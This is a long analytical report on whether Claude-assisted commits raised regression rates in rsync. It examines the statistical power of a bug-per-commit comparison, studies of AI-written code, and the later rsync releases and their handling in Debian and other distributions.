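Purslane's table suggests that dividing by commits doesn't remove the effect of a release's size. All eleven earlier releases with more than 200 commits have fewer than 3 bugs per 10 commits, while eight of the nine with the highest rates have fewer than 70 commits. Users keep reporting old and new bugs even when little has changed since the last release, which raises the rate when there are few commits. This makes small releases, including 3.4.3, look worse than they are. Of the thirteen earlier releases with between 20 and 70 commits,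 five have higher rates than 3.4.3 and eight have lower ones, which again makes it fairly ordinary. Only one of the thirteen has a lower rate than 3.4.2.

The more serious objection is that AI may increase the number of commits, which a count of bugs per commit doesn't reflect. If Claude helps a maintainer make three times as many changes, each as likely to contain a bug as before, users meet three times as many bugs, but the number per 10 commits stays the same. jonquark made this point by comparing 500 changed lines containing five bugs with 50,000 changed lines containing 500. germanjoey thought that someone who wanted rsync's situation to look harmless would choose exactly this measure.

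Purslane replied that the extra commits came from the flood of security reports and weren't a sign of vibe coding. This answers the charge of carelessness well, but it doesn't help a user whose backup has stopped. jonquark then checked the table and withdrew part of the objection, because neither Claude release had an unusual number of commits.

The 50 commits in 3.4.2 took 468 days, while the 34 in 3.4.3 took 22, a pace about fourteen times as fast. If AI makes it easy to add many commits that change only the tests or the automatic builds, those commits lower the number of bugs per commit without making rsync more reliable. The rewrite of the test suite came too late to affect the figures for 3.4.3, but in a later count it could easily make the next release look more reliable than it is.

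Purslane later added a comparison by lines of code. The Claude releases changed far more lines than earlier ones but did not have more bugs, and Purslane would have expected more bugs if Claude were making things worse. rakel_rakel answered that the same number of bugs in more code was still a loss, unless the program needed the extra code. A wordy programmer also has fewer bugs per line than a concise one who makes the same mistakes.

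Version 3.4.3 has 23 reported bugs in total, and 14 of the 35 earlier releases have more. Comparing totals rather than bugs per commit avoids the question of how much each commit should count, but it brings back the problem of time, since 3.4.1's 102 bugs were reported over 468 days and 3.4.3's 23 in little more than two weeks.

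## Whether the count can settle what Claude did

A test can fail to find an effect because there is none or because the test is too weak to detect it. *Statistical power* is the chance that a test will detect a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually want at least 80 percent. In the Hacker News discussion of *Did Claude Increase Bugs in rsync?*, a commenter called xmddmx suspected that Purslane's count was "grossly under-powered" and pointed out that one could calculate its power. The table Purslane published on 5 June contains everything needed to do so.

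### How large an effect the test could find

Purslane compared the average bug rate of the two Claude releases with the averages of all 595 pairs of earlier releases. For the p-value to fall below 0.05, at most 29 of those pairs could have an average at least as high as that of the Claude releases. But release 3.4.1, with 113.33 bugs per 10 commits, belongs to 34 pairs, each of which averages more than 56. The Claude releases would therefore have needed to average about 57, fifteen times the 3.78 that Purslane observed.

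If 3.4.2 had kept its four bugs, 3.4.3 would have needed 385 bugs instead of 23. Users would have had to report 24 a day for 16 days, more than twice the total for any other release in the table.

Leaving out 3.4.1 makes the test more sensitive. The test then has 561 pairs, and the threshold for the Claude releases' average is about 11.9, a little over three times the observed figure. Release 3.4.3 could have reached that with 79 bugs. Treating 3.4.0 and 3.4.1 as one release makes the threshold 12.6.

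The same table gives the test's power if Claude multiplies the bug rate of every release it works on by some fixed number. The power is the share of pairs of earlier releases for which the test would have given a p-value below 0.05 if both bug rates had been multiplied by that number.

| True effect of Claude on the bug rate | Chance of p below 0.05, all 35 earlier releases | The same without 3.4.1 |
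|---|---|---|
| None (a false alarm) | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Twice as many bugs | 5.7% | 31% |
| Three times as many | 6.1% | 42% |
| Ten times as many | 38% | 75% |

With all the releases included, the test is barely more likely to detect a doubling of the bug rate than to raise a false alarm, and it would usually miss even a tenfold increase. If Claude had doubled the rate, a result at least as reassuring as Purslane's 0.46 would still have occurred 39 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent if Claude had made no difference.

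Weighting the bugs by severity, as Purslane did later, could not fix this. Each release appears in 2/*n* of the possible pairs among *n* releases, so with fewer than 40 earlier releases, a single extreme one is enough to prevent a significant result. Herm-an's Workshop's *The rsync Outrage Had No Data. Now It Does* (2026) gives release 3.4.1 a weighted score of 39.39 per 10 commits and the Claude releases an average of 1.65. Every pair that includes 3.4.1 averages at least 19.7, so the Claude releases would have had to score about twelve times as high as they did to match even the lowest of those averages.

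Fisher's exact test was weaker still. If both of Claude's releases had landed above the historical median, the worst possible outcome for Claude, the p-value would have been (19 × 18) ÷ (37 × 36), or 26 percent. The actual p-value was 74 percent, which Purslane first read as "a decisive no", but no possible outcome would have been statistically significant.

AI Beat praised the analysis, saying its method "would have caught a real signal if one existed". The table above shows that this is wrong for any effect of a plausible size. In logicprog's thread about the analysis, sfink correctly argued that two releases at the end of the timeline could never have ruled out the idea that Claude made no difference, so presenting them as proof of that idea was even less sound.

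### Absence of evidence and the burden of proof

runarberg made the same objection at greater length. Purslane had shown an absence of evidence and then, according to runarberg, concluded that there was evidence of absence. Researchers who run twenty tests will find about one "significant" result by luck, and runarberg thought Purslane had made the opposite mistake, by taking too small a sample and drawing a conclusion from a *high* p-value. The honest course was to admit that there was too little data and move on.

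Purslane replied that this was "sort of the point". The people who blamed Claude had drawn a far more confident conclusion from the same two releases. They were making the positive claim, so they had to support it. Purslane only wanted to show that the bug counts didn't support it. Another commenter, MostlyStable, agreed that the analysis was more rigorous than anything behind the accusation, and that this was good enough until somebody did better.

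This works as a reply to the accusers. Someone who says that Claude ruined rsync should have more evidence than a broken backup and a co-author line. But the burden of proof only determines who has to argue next. If the accusers fail to prove that Claude did harm, it doesn't follow that Claude did none, and anyone who claims it did none has to prove that too.

The accusers also had evidence that the count leaves out. A user whose command works in 3.4.1 and fails in 3.4.3 can tell that something broke without statistics on past releases. But the failure doesn't show whether a fix written by hand would have done better, and sfink suspected that the heated complaints rested mostly on what people already believed about AI code.

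runarberg didn't think such beliefs were out of place. With so little data, one can start from what one already thinks and adjust it as evidence comes in, which is the Bayesian approach to statistics. The adjustment here is small. Take someone who gives even odds to two possibilities, that Claude had no effect and that it doubled the bug rate. Learning that the result was at least this reassuring would move them to about 58 to 42 in favour of no effect. Everyone can keep more or less the opinion they arrived with, which may be why the argument didn't end.

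Purslane's strongest position came in the exchange with runarberg, where Purslane said only that these two Claude releases looked ordinary, without predicting how later ones would turn out. The rank of each release supports that description without any p-value. A third commenter, wzdd, was happy with the conclusion that one can't tell yet, and found it useful to see actual numbers when so many people were sure one way or the other.

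*Did Claude Increase Bugs in rsync?* claimed more than that when Purslane first published it. The table compares its main statements with what the data support.

| Statement on the page | What the data allow |
|---|---|
| The Claude releases are "statistically indistinguishable" from earlier ones | True, but it would also be true if they had several times as many bugs |
| The outrage picked out one bad release, and the link to Claude is "noise" | People did go looking for Claude because something had broken. But the faults had causes in the code, which a count can't rule in or out |
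| Claude may have halved the bug rate, though chance could explain it | Fair as far as it goes, but the median points the other way |
| The direction, at least, is "not harmful" | Unsupported |
| Nothing shows that Claude "clearly made things worse" | True of the bug counts |
| The regressions don't speak for themselves, because 3.4.1 was worse and nobody noticed | Regressions do happen without Claude, but the rate for 3.4.1 is mostly an artefact of how long it was the newest release |
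| There is "no reason to expect a regime break" | Unsupported, since Tridgell's tools, workload and pace had all changed within months |

The most important claim is "not harmful," but the page granted that chance could account for the whole difference, and if so, it could also account for the direction. A rough calculation on the logarithms of the rates, which limits the influence of 3.4.1, puts the rate for Claude's releases about 9 percent above that of the typical earlier release. The 95 percent range around that estimate runs from a ninth of the typical rate to ten times it, so the result is consistent with either harm or benefit.

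More releases would narrow the range only slowly. Rates in rsync's history vary so much that detecting a doubled rate with 80 percent power would take at least 30 Claude releases, even if the earlier rate were known exactly. rsync took about 25 years to produce the 37 releases in the table.

### Three ways AI could have caused the regressions

People who argued over whether "AI broke rsync" often meant different things. Some meant that Claude writes worse code than Tridgell would. Others meant that Claude lets one person change more of the program at once, so more goes wrong even if each change is as good as before. *Did Claude Increase Bugs in rsync?* quotes jbert on Lobsters, who, like the developer on Go, blamed the rise in AI-found security holes, reasoning that more fixes bring more regressions, whoever writes them.

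If a release contains *N* changes and each causes *r* regressions on average, users see *N* × *r* regressions. Worse code raises *r*, while a faster maintainer or a longer list of holes raises *N*. Purslane divided bugs by commits, which estimates *r*, so the count is evidence only about whether Claude writes worse code.

*N* did rise. In a reply to GodelNumbering, wolletd noted that rsync had gained about as many commits in two months as in the previous two years, and took this as a sign that somebody was getting carried away with AI. The flood of security reports could also explain the increase. Both probably contributed, since the reports gave Tridgell more work and Claude made it possible for him to do it.

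Looking at what the extra commits were for would help separate the two explanations. A fix for a reported security hole would have been needed with or without Claude. A change that nobody had asked for, such as wiping all newly allocated memory, is the kind of work a maintainer takes on when it requires less effort. The symlink defences in 3.4.3 fall in between, because they began with a real hole, and Tridgell and an AI audit then searched for the same weakness elsewhere. If most of the regressions came from fixes to reported holes, jbert is right, but if they came from optional work, Claude's speed is the better explanation.

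Some other projects refuse AI-written code but receive the same AI-written reports, so they could serve as a comparison. If their security releases began breaking things as often as rsync's did, the reports alone would be enough to explain rsync's breakage.

To find out whether Claude writes worse code, one would have to compare *r* with and without Claude for the same kind of change. Even then, the three explanations are hard to separate, because a maintainer who makes more changes has less time to check each one. According to amluto, the models are right a remarkable fraction of the time, so the backlog shrinks, the work is fun, and "you let your guard down". On that account, *r* goes up because *N* did, even if the model's code is no worse than the maintainer's.

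sfink raised a possibility that none of these counts would catch. AI-written code might have about as many bugs as other code but of a kind that bothers users more, because the models work towards passing tests and closing holes, and old behaviour that no test covers is easy to lose along the way. The --link-dest fault looks just like that. Purslane pointed out that Tridgell had said he put security first on purpose, so the preference may have been his. To test the idea, one could take security fixes with and without AI help and compare how often each broke something that used to work.

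### Better ways to find out

A single fault can be traced without statistics. WesolyKubeczek complained on Hacker News that one command which worked in 3.4.1 and failed in 3.4.3 would have been enough to *bisect* the problem. Bisecting means building the version halfway between the two, running the command, and repeating this on whichever half contains the change from working to failing. By Purslane's count there are 84 commits between those releases, so it would take at most seven builds to find the one responsible.

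To do this for every bug in a project's history, researchers use a shortcut called SZZ. *Between the Commits* (2026) defines SZZ as taking the lines that a bug fix changed and running `git blame` on them to find the commit that last touched each line. SZZ then attributes the bug to that commit. This would fix the worst flaw in Purslane's count, which attributed old bugs to whatever release was newest.

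SZZ has trouble with some of the faults that matter in rsync, though. When a fix only adds code, as with the missing retry that cyphar noticed, SZZ has no altered line to trace. It also needs a list of bug fixes, which researchers often build by searching commit messages for words such as "fix" and "crash". In rsync that list would include the security fixes, and SZZ would trace them to whoever wrote the vulnerable code years ago. Human authors would look worse simply because people have had longer to find holes in their code.

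Once each bug is traced to a commit, the commits still have to be comparable. A new test and a change to the secure open carry very different risks, and AI help may be more common in one than in the other. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) therefore pairs each AI-involved commit with similar human ones. Even so, the AI-involved commits touched fewer files, changed fewer lines and were rarer in the 30 days before a release, when a mistake is most likely to reach users. A raw comparison would therefore make the AI look better than it should. The bias in rsync would run the other way, because 28 of the 34 commits in a hurried security release name Claude.

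Observing every release for the same period, say 30 days, would work only if researchers assigned each report to the version the user was running, even if a newer version had come out.

rsync also offers a partial natural experiment. Along with 3.4.4, Tridgell prepared patches that add the fixes to the older versions 3.2.7 and 3.4.1, for distributors who stay on those. imurray mentioned on Hacker News that Ubuntu had put security fixes into its 3.4.1 package on the day 3.4.3 came out, but didn't know whether the regressions had come with them. Machines with such packages run the fixes without most of the other recent changes. If their users met the same faults as users of 3.4.3, the fixes must be the cause and the rest of the new work is in the clear. That would not show whether Claude wrote the fixes badly.

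Only an experiment could properly show whether using Claude makes regressions more likely. A maintainer would toss a coin for each fix to decide whether to write it with Claude, and the same people would review both kinds. Suppose one in ten fixes written by hand causes a regression, and two in ten written with Claude do. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 200 fixes of each kind. rsync had only about 130 commits in total in the year before the dispute, so rsync alone can't provide this kind of answer.

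### Studies of other projects

mikaeluman, another Hacker News commenter, expected that academics would have to settle the matter with a study across many repositories. Several such studies appeared in 2025 and 2026, and they disagree partly because they measure different things.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) comes closest to addressing the question about rsync. It uses SZZ to compare pull requests by AI agents with those by people, and finds that a slightly smaller proportion of the commits in the agents' pull requests were later found to have introduced bugs. The difference was small at every stage of a project's life. The study identifies bug fixes by keyword, so it has the weakness described above.

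*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) suggests the opposite. It measures how open-source projects changed after adopting Cursor, an AI code editor, and compares them with projects that had not adopted it. Warnings from automated code checkers rose by 30.3 percent and code complexity by 41.6 percent, and both increases persisted. The gain in speed was significant only in the first two months. But a warning does not establish that there is a regression, and complex code may work well for years. The projects were also written in JavaScript, TypeScript and Python, using AI models from 2025 or earlier.

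*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has the most careful design. It studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company that had told its engineers to double their output with AI. It compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, and used colleagues whose use of AI had not changed in those months to account for the general trend. This avoids the problem that keen users of AI were more productive to begin with.

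Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and kept rising with practice, until the company reached its target after ten months. The added pull requests were larger than before, and more of them were features and bug fixes. The proportion of changes the company had to undo stayed flat, as did the number of fixes made after merging. So *N* doubled and *r* didn't change, which favours the view that AI brings more change over the view that it brings worse code. But each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and reviewers increasingly approved them without comment.

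Much of this may not carry over to one expert maintaining a C program from 1996. The company's older repositories showed almost no gain in output. If rsync is like them, Claude's speed explains less of the jump in commits, and the flood of reports explains more. The company's engineers also had colleagues to review their work and customers on a single service, where a fault shows up quickly. Tridgell usually reviewed his own code, and his users run rsync on machines he has never seen.

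*Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) is the closest match for the code itself. It gives language models 212 real tasks from eight open-source projects, including the video program FFmpeg, the file server Vsftpd and the encryption library wolfSSL. Most of the tasks were bug fixes of 4 to 15 lines. Depending on the model, between 2 and 32 of the results failed to compile. However, nobody with Tridgell's knowledge was there to correct the models, and a 15-line task is much smaller than a new defence for eleven file operations.

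Any comparison of AI-written and human-written code also depends on knowing which is which. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in a collection of more than 180 million repositories. Searching only for the account that Claude Code can commit under would have found 3.3 percent of them. Most of the rest were identified by co-author lines and similar marks in the commit messages. In a later snapshot, more than a third of the projects that contained Claude's configuration files had no commit marked as Claude's. Some of the "human" code in these studies is therefore probably Claude's, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are. rsync is easier to study because Tridgell left the co-author line in his commit messages.

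## What happened in the releases that followed

When the rsync project released version 3.4.4 on 8 June, it gave two reasons on its website for the trouble with 3.4.3. The tests for the 3.4 series had covered too little, and too few people had tried the release by hand on different kinds of system, because a security release can't have a wide public trial.

Both reasons fit part of what went wrong. Half of the ten reports of new faults in 3.4.3 were about failed builds, which a developer finds only by compiling the program on a machine that lacks the header or call in question. Tests could have caught the faults in path handling. Release 3.4.3 included nine tests for its security fixes, but judging by their names in rsync's release notes, each checks that rsync blocks an attack or refuses a request. For instance, alt-dest-symlink-race concerns attackers who misuse an alternative basis directory.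 No test checked that a daemon without chroot would still accept ../monday from an ordinary user.

The embargo explains less than the project implied. Most of the failed builds trace back to the commit of 30 April that switched the secure open to openat2. According to its message, which Debian reproduces, that commit fixed a publicly reported problem, #715, and used a test from a public pull request, so it did not need to be kept secret. Tridgell had 20 days to offer it for testing on older systems. The embargo did keep testers from trying the other large change, the guards on eleven file operations.

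Neither reason explains why anyone wrote the faults. The project didn't mention Claude, the pace of the work or the false statement in the code about "..", which cyphar had found just by reading. The website also announced a larger development team with more security experts, a remedy that did address how the faults came to be written.

### More testers and reviewers

Release 3.4.4, described in its notes as a "conservative point release", contained only bug fixes. Zen Dodd, a contributor, reviewed all of them, so this time Tridgell wasn't the only person to check his own work. The project also began automatically building the stable branch and running its separate regression tests. Release 3.4.4 went 65 days without needing a follow-up release to fix it. That is a good sign, though a release that contains only fixes has few chances to break anything.

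Tridgell wanted more people to test the fixes in the next security release before they became public. In his 8 June announcement, he apologised for the regressions and described a new private mailing list, rsync-security, for anyone willing to test 3.5.0. He had started the list with people involved in past rsync security issues. Others could join most easily if someone vouched for them, either a person Tridgell already trusted or a member of the private list where Linux distributors share embargoed fixes.

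This is a sensible way to keep a secret, but it tends to leave out the people who would find faults like those in 3.4.3. Those faults appeared on old machines and in backup scripts, whose owners are seldom known to anyone on a distributors' security list. A distributor can compile rsync on many systems, which would probably have caught the failed builds, but people on the list are less likely to rotate backups through a daemon without chroot.

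By August the project also had six new administrators: Dodd, Omar Elsayed, Will Sargeant, Paul Mackerras, Aleksa Sarai and Leonid Bugaev. In the notes for 3.5.0, Tridgell thanks them for sorting reports, writing tests and reviewing pull requests, and writes that the number of security issues would otherwise have been "quite overwhelming". Mackerras is rsync's other original author, and Elsayed had reported one of the flaws fixed in 3.4.3. Sarai is cyphar, who had criticised the new code in June.

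The administrators also drew up guidelines for distinguishing security issues from expected behaviour, which Tridgell found surprisingly difficult in some cases. The project needed them for cases such as symlinks. When a user points rsync at a symlink, following it may be a security hole or what the user wanted, depending on who made the symlink.

### The 33 flaws in 3.5.0

Tridgell released 3.5.0 on 12 August, twelve weeks after 3.4.3. It fixed 33 CVEs, which the project rated as one critical, 17 high and 15 medium. They were found through an audit of path handling and the daemon, reports from outside researchers, and *fuzzing*, which is feeding a program large amounts of malformed data to see if it fails. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, reported five memory errors found by fuzzing. Filipe Casal of Trail of Bits, a security company, supplied what Tridgell calls a "huge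 trove" of tests and reports under the Patch the Planet programme.

As Linuxiac's *Rsync 3.5 File Synchronization Tool Released with 33 Security Fixes* points out, many of the flaws involve symlinks and paths. By a count of the release notes, 13 of the 33 let someone use a symlink to make rsync read, write or delete outside the directory it should stay in. Others are memory errors that a malformed message can trigger, ways to tie up a daemon so that nobody else can connect, and access rules that fail to keep people out. The critical flaw is in the last group and affects only daemons behind a proxy, where a client could give a false address to get around a ban.

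The advisories reproduced on Debian's package tracker give a clear starting version for eleven of the flaws.

| Release in which the flaw began | Date of that release | Flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 and 2.3.3 | Before 2004 | 2 |
| 3.0.0 and 3.0.1 | March and April 2008 | 3 |
| 3.1.0 | September 2013 | 3 |
| 3.2.3 | August 2020 | 1 |
| 3.2.5 | August 2022 | 1 |
| 3.4.2 | April 2026 | 1 |

Ten of the eleven flaws are older than any commit that names Claude. This supports Tridgell's claim that rsync needed much stronger defences, because people wrote these flaws by hand and nobody fixed them for years, in two cases for more than two decades. The flaw from 3.2.5 is a memory error in a function that appears to have come in with Davison's security fix of that month, which also left some users' backups hanging.

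The newest flaw involves multithreaded compression, a feature introduced in 3.4.2. A client could ask a daemon for any number of threads until 3.5.0 set a limit of eight. Only nine of the 50 commits in 3.4.2 name Claude, and it isn't clear whether any of them added this feature.

At least two of the 33 flaws are similar to ones that 3.4.3 had just fixed. In 3.4.3, Tridgell stopped bans on hostnames from failing under one daemon setting, but they could still fail whenever the daemon couldn't look up the banned name. Version 3.5.0 fixed this. The other flaw is a crash in the daemon, similar to one that 3.4.3 fixed in the client. Both would fit seanedwards's complaint that coding agents fix only the problem as reported. But one of the flaws in 3.4.3 was left over from an earlier incomplete fix, so this habit may be as much Tridgell's as Claude's, or the result of haste.

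According to the project, every fix in 3.5.0 has a test that fails on the old code. The rewritten test suite had lacked this kind of evidence. Such a test shows that the hole existed and that the fix closes it, but not whether the fix also breaks something users rely on, as happened in 3.4.3.

### What 3.5.0 broke

Within four days of the release, Debian (2026) had prepared a package that included three of the project's own patches for regressions. One fixed a problem with compiling rsync on one type of machine for use on another, one repaired rrsync (a script that confines a remote user to one directory), and the third concerned only the test suite.

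Debian's notes to its users describe a regression that more people were likely to meet. Suppose someone runs this command:

`rsync -a --exclude-from=<(grep -v '^#' rules) /home/ana/ /backups/ana/`

The file `rules` lists what to leave out of the backup, and `grep` removes its comment lines. The shell then gives rsync a path such as `/dev/fd/63`, which leads to a *pipe*, a stream of data with no file behind it. Release 3.5.0 checks paths like this one directory at a time, so that an attacker can't plant a symlink along the way. The new code couldn't open a pipe, so rsync stopped with "No such file or directory". Users could avoid the error by writing the list to a real file first.

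Release 3.5.1, which Linuxiac reported on 21 September, fixed this and several related faults. According to Linuxiac, users can again name a source path that runs through a symlinked directory, and rsync again treats the paths in a --files-from list as the user's own choice. The project also reversed its decision to reject --max-alloc=0, which it had blocked in 3.5.0 as a security flaw because the setting turned off a memory limit. In 3.5.1, the value is accepted again but means the highest limit rsync allows, which keeps the protection and lets old scripts run.

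Other deliberate changes stayed. rsync now follows a symlink in a destination path only if the symlink belongs to root (the administrator's account) or to the user running rsync. If root runs a nightly script that backs up to /backup, and /backup is a symlink that another user made to a larger disk, the backup now fails. This looks like a regression to the script's owner, but the release notes announce the change, and the option --insecure-links restores the old behaviour. By contrast, users of 3.4.3 had no warning about the change to relative basis directories and no option to restore them.

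One fault, in how rsync looks for matching blocks, took longer to fix. Many blocks may share the same quick checksum, and rsync then has to compare their reliable checksums one by one, which can be extremely slow for a file full of repeated data. A user had publicly reported the slowness in 2021, as issue #217, and the project now recognised that an attacker could use it to exhaust a server's processor. Release 3.5.0 therefore limited how many blocks rsync examines at each position.

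But rsync could now reach the limit before it found the right block, and then send data that the receiver already had. Linuxiac's *Rsync 3.5.2 Fixes Security Vulnerability, Improves Interrupted Transfers* (2026) describes a fix for this problem in large files with long empty or repeated stretches. The article doesn't link the limit to 3.5.0, though it seems to be the same one. If so, the problem was fixed on 4 November, after 84 days. The fault resembles a milder form of #915, since rsync sends too much data but still makes a correct copy and reports no error.

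The limit also left open a second route to the same attack. Release 3.5.2 fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-119741, which scores 7.5 on the older severity scale and 8.7 on the newer one. Pogorelec notes that it affects every version up to 3.5.1 and that an attacker needs no account to exploit it on a public module. The project has now changed the search for matching blocks twice in three months, first to limit it and then to correct the limit and close the second route.

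Release 3.5.2 fixed several other faults. The most worrying for backups affected transfers that used --append and --inplace together. If such a transfer was interrupted, rsync could write the last 256 kilobytes twice, leaving a damaged file for the next attempt to build on. The fault's age is unknown.

### Comparing 3.4.3 with 3.5.0

The table compares the two security releases. The regression counts are rough, because the first comes mainly from reports on GitHub and the second from Debian's notes and Linuxiac's summaries.

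| | 3.4.3 | 3.5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| CVEs fixed | 6 | 33 |
| Time since the previous release | 22 days | 65 days |
| Distinct regressions known | 5 to 7 | 6 or 7 |
| Failure most likely to go unnoticed | Every nightly backup becomes a full copy | Some transfers send more data than necessary |
| Time to the first repair release | 19 days | 40 days |

If each fix had carried the same risk in both releases, 3.5.0 should have broken about thirty things. jbert's explanation that more fixes bring more regressions is therefore incomplete, because the risk per fix can fall sharply. It fell partly because many of the 33 fixes only reject malformed values that no honest client would send. The longer preparation, extra testers and second reviewer probably lowered it further.

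The regressions in 3.5.0 also seem to have been less harmful. The broken pipe and the rejected memory setting both stopped rsync with an error message, which an administrator can see and act on. A nightly script whose output nobody reads can still fail unnoticed for weeks, but these failures won't fill the disk.

Repairs took longer to reach users. The delay may have been deliberate, since 3.5.1 also brought new features and a new version of the protocol, and work on the pipe fault had begun by 16 August, four days after the release. In May, Tridgell had also taken four days after the release of 3.4.3 to write the first of the repairs that AlmaLinux distributes. In both cases users then had to wait for a release or for their distributor to add the patch. Going back to 3.4.4 in August would have meant giving up 33 security fixes.

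Most of the problems were again in path handling. This was at least the fourth time since 2022 that rsync's developers had tightened it and broken legitimate paths, and this time they had more people, more tests and one of the best-qualified reviewers in the world for this type of code. That makes it harder to blame the faults in 3.4.3 on Claude alone. But comparing 3.4.3 with 3.5.0 can't show how much Claude contributed to those faults, because almost everything else changed between them, and nobody has published how much of 3.5.0 Claude helped to write.

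### AI in the project since June

No announcement since June suggests that Tridgell has stopped using AI. The latest firm evidence of his own use is the review by Codex and Claude that he posted on cyphar's pull request in early June. He probably kept using such tools for 3.5.0, given the amount of work, but the release notes don't mention any model or how the fixes were written.

The release notes mention OpenAI once, crediting Casal, "in collaboration with OpenAI", with reporting, fixing and testing the security flaw in multi-threaded compression.

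rsync does not appear to have published any rules on AI-written contributions. The guidelines that the administrators drew up are about security reports. A contributor therefore has no written instruction on whether to keep a co-author line, or on how closely a person must review what a model has written. Anyone who wanted to repeat Purslane's count for the 3.5 series would have to rely on whatever each developer chose to leave in the commit messages.

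## Debian, other distributions and the alternatives to rsync

Most people get rsync from a *distribution* rather than from the project's website. A distribution is an organisation, such as Debian, Ubuntu or Fedora, that collects thousands of free programs, compiles them and delivers them as a complete system with regular updates. For each program, a *package maintainer* chooses the version and can add patches to it. Samuel Henrique does this for rsync in Debian, so people who disliked what Tridgell was doing could also appeal to Henrique.

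Debian offers several versions of its system at once. New packages go into *unstable*, move to *testing* after some days, and eventually become part of the next *stable* release. People run stable on servers because its programs normally keep the same version for as long as Debian supports the release. Debian usually *backports* security fixes, which means adapting them to the older code. In May 2026 the stable release, Debian 13, had rsync 3.4.1, and its predecessor, Debian 12, had 3.2.7.

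### The request to go back

On 29 May, someone filed Debian bug #1138239, titled "Consider reverting to pre-LLM version". (Claude is an LLM, or large language model.) By then, rsync 3.4.3 had been in testing for six days, according to Debian's package tracker. Stable had never moved to it, so the request could only concern the development versions.

Henrique uploaded rsync 3.4.4 to Debian unstable on 8 June, the day Tridgell released it, and it reached testing three days later. Debian did not return to 3.4.1, the last version before the AI-assisted commits, nine of which name Claude in 3.4.2. Doing so would have meant leaving six known security holes open or backporting the fixes.

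Debian had already backported the fixes for stable. On 20 May it announced patched versions of 3.4.1 and 3.2.7, using rsync's own commits. The patches added to 3.4.1 include a commit of 30 April that switched the secure open to openat2 and names Claude Opus 4.7 as co-author. Code from an AI-assisted commit was therefore available in stable nine days before the request, in a package still numbered 3.4.1. Writing in October, Sibaud dated the disputed versions' arrival in stable to the later move to 3.5.0. That is true of the version numbers, but some of the code had been there since May.

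### Old versions with new fixes

Backporting is a lot of work. The May update changed 42 files in Debian's package of 3.4.1 and added 6,347 lines. For the older 3.2.7, Debian changed 71 files and added 8,701 lines. These figures exaggerate the changes to rsync itself, because most of the files are patches, which also contain explanations and some unchanged code around each alteration. But fixing six flaws took dozens of patches. Some of the patches have no obvious connection with security, such as one that corrects the time in the log file. The set for 3.2.7 also includes fixes from January 2025.

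Tridgell does part of this work for the distributors. With 3.4.4, he supplied two sets of patches for each of the two old versions. One set applied to the original release, and the other to the last security update, for distributors who had already shipped it. He again prepared patches for both versions for 3.5.0.

Staying on an old version did not protect people from the regressions. Ubuntu 25.10 kept 3.4.1 and added the May fixes to it. According to the changelog in UbuntuUpdates.org's *Package "rsync"*, Ubuntu had to issue another update on 8 June, headed "SECURITY REGRESSION", with the repairs that rsync had backported from 3.4.4. This answers imurray's question on Hacker News, because the regressions came with the security patches and users could run into them without the rest of the recent work on rsync. Ubuntu took over the repairs as a group, so the changelog doesn't show which faults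 its users had met.

Backports also caused bugs before any rsync commit mentioned Claude. In January 2025, *A warning about rsync in stable* (2025) warned Debian users that a security update from three days earlier had broken the -H option, which preserves hard links. People use -H when they copy a folder of rotated backups to another disk, because without it each hard link becomes a full copy. Debian had fixed the option by the time the warning went out.

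Fedora 43 seems to have skipped 3.4.3, the release that caused the regressions. *rsync-3.4.4-1.fc43* (mruprich, 2026) moved it to 3.4.4 and listed all six flaws fixed in 3.4.3 among those the update fixed. Fedora 43 users avoided the regressions but had to wait at least 19 days longer for the security fixes. Fedora can release an update once its testers' ratings add up to three points, and this one had three comments. One tester found no regressions, another wrote "my backup scripts work fine", and the third was pleased that --open-noatime worked again after being broken since 3.4.1.

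### Debian's stable release moves to 3.5.0

Sibaud reports that on 15 September Henrique announced Debian would fix the 33 flaws by moving to 3.5.0, because he did not want to backport each fix. He could have used Tridgell's patch sets, but the six fixes in May had already taken dozens of patches. Adding 33 more fixes would probably have produced code that behaved much like 3.5.0 but was run by far fewer people.

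Henrique seems to have had this in mind for some time. In his notes for the first Debian package of 3.5.0, dated 16 August, he promised that Debian would remove the warning about the broken pipes once the pipes worked again, so that "Stable users don't get notified of a fixed problem".

The table shows when the fixes from each security release reached the different versions of Debian.

| Version of Debian | Fixes from 3.4.3 | Fixes from 3.5.0 |
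|---|---|---|
| Unstable | 20 May, as 3.4.3 | 17 August, as 3.5.0 |
| Testing | 23 May, as 3.4.3 | 26 August, as 3.5.0 |
| Debian 13 (stable) | 20 May, as patches to 3.4.1 | 28 September, as 3.5.0 |
| Debian 12 | 20 May, as patches to 3.2.7 | 9 November, as 3.5.0 |
| Debian 11 | 20 May, as patches to 3.2.3, with one flaw postponed | None by 11 November |

In May, Debian's stable users had the fixes on the day of the release. In August they waited 47 days, and users of Debian 12 waited 89. Attackers could read descriptions of all 33 flaws during that time. Debian's *CVE-2026-53793*, about a flaw that lets a client escape the part of a module it is meant to stay in, listed both Debian versions as vulnerable. Debian's *CVE-2026-53785*, about another flaw, shows that the security updates for both versions include the fix.

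Nobody updates Debian 11's version of rsync, and Debian's package tracker lists 35 open security issues in it, one from 2022, one from May 2026 and all 33 from August. The true number is lower, because Debian 11 has rsync 3.2.3 and two of the 33 flaws were introduced later, in 3.2.5 and 3.4.2. The rsync project says, in a note that FreeBSD reproduces, that many of the flaws affect far fewer versions than "everything before 3.5.0", but several are old enough to affect 3.2.3.

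The move also brought the kind of changes that people choose stable to avoid. The old rsync daemon skipped a ban on a hostname that no longer exists. The new one refuses the connection because it can't check whether the client is the banned computer, so one outdated entry can block clients that were never banned. The rsync-ssl script, which makes encrypted connections, now checks the server's certificate and rejects one issued for a different name. Both changes make rsync safer, but either can break backups that used to work.

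### The vote on AI tools

While Debian was preparing its packages of 3.5.0, its developers were voting on AI. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) sets out eight proposals, which the developers discussed from 23 July and voted on from 15 to 28 August. Debian (2026) reports that 425 of the 1,045 eligible developers voted.

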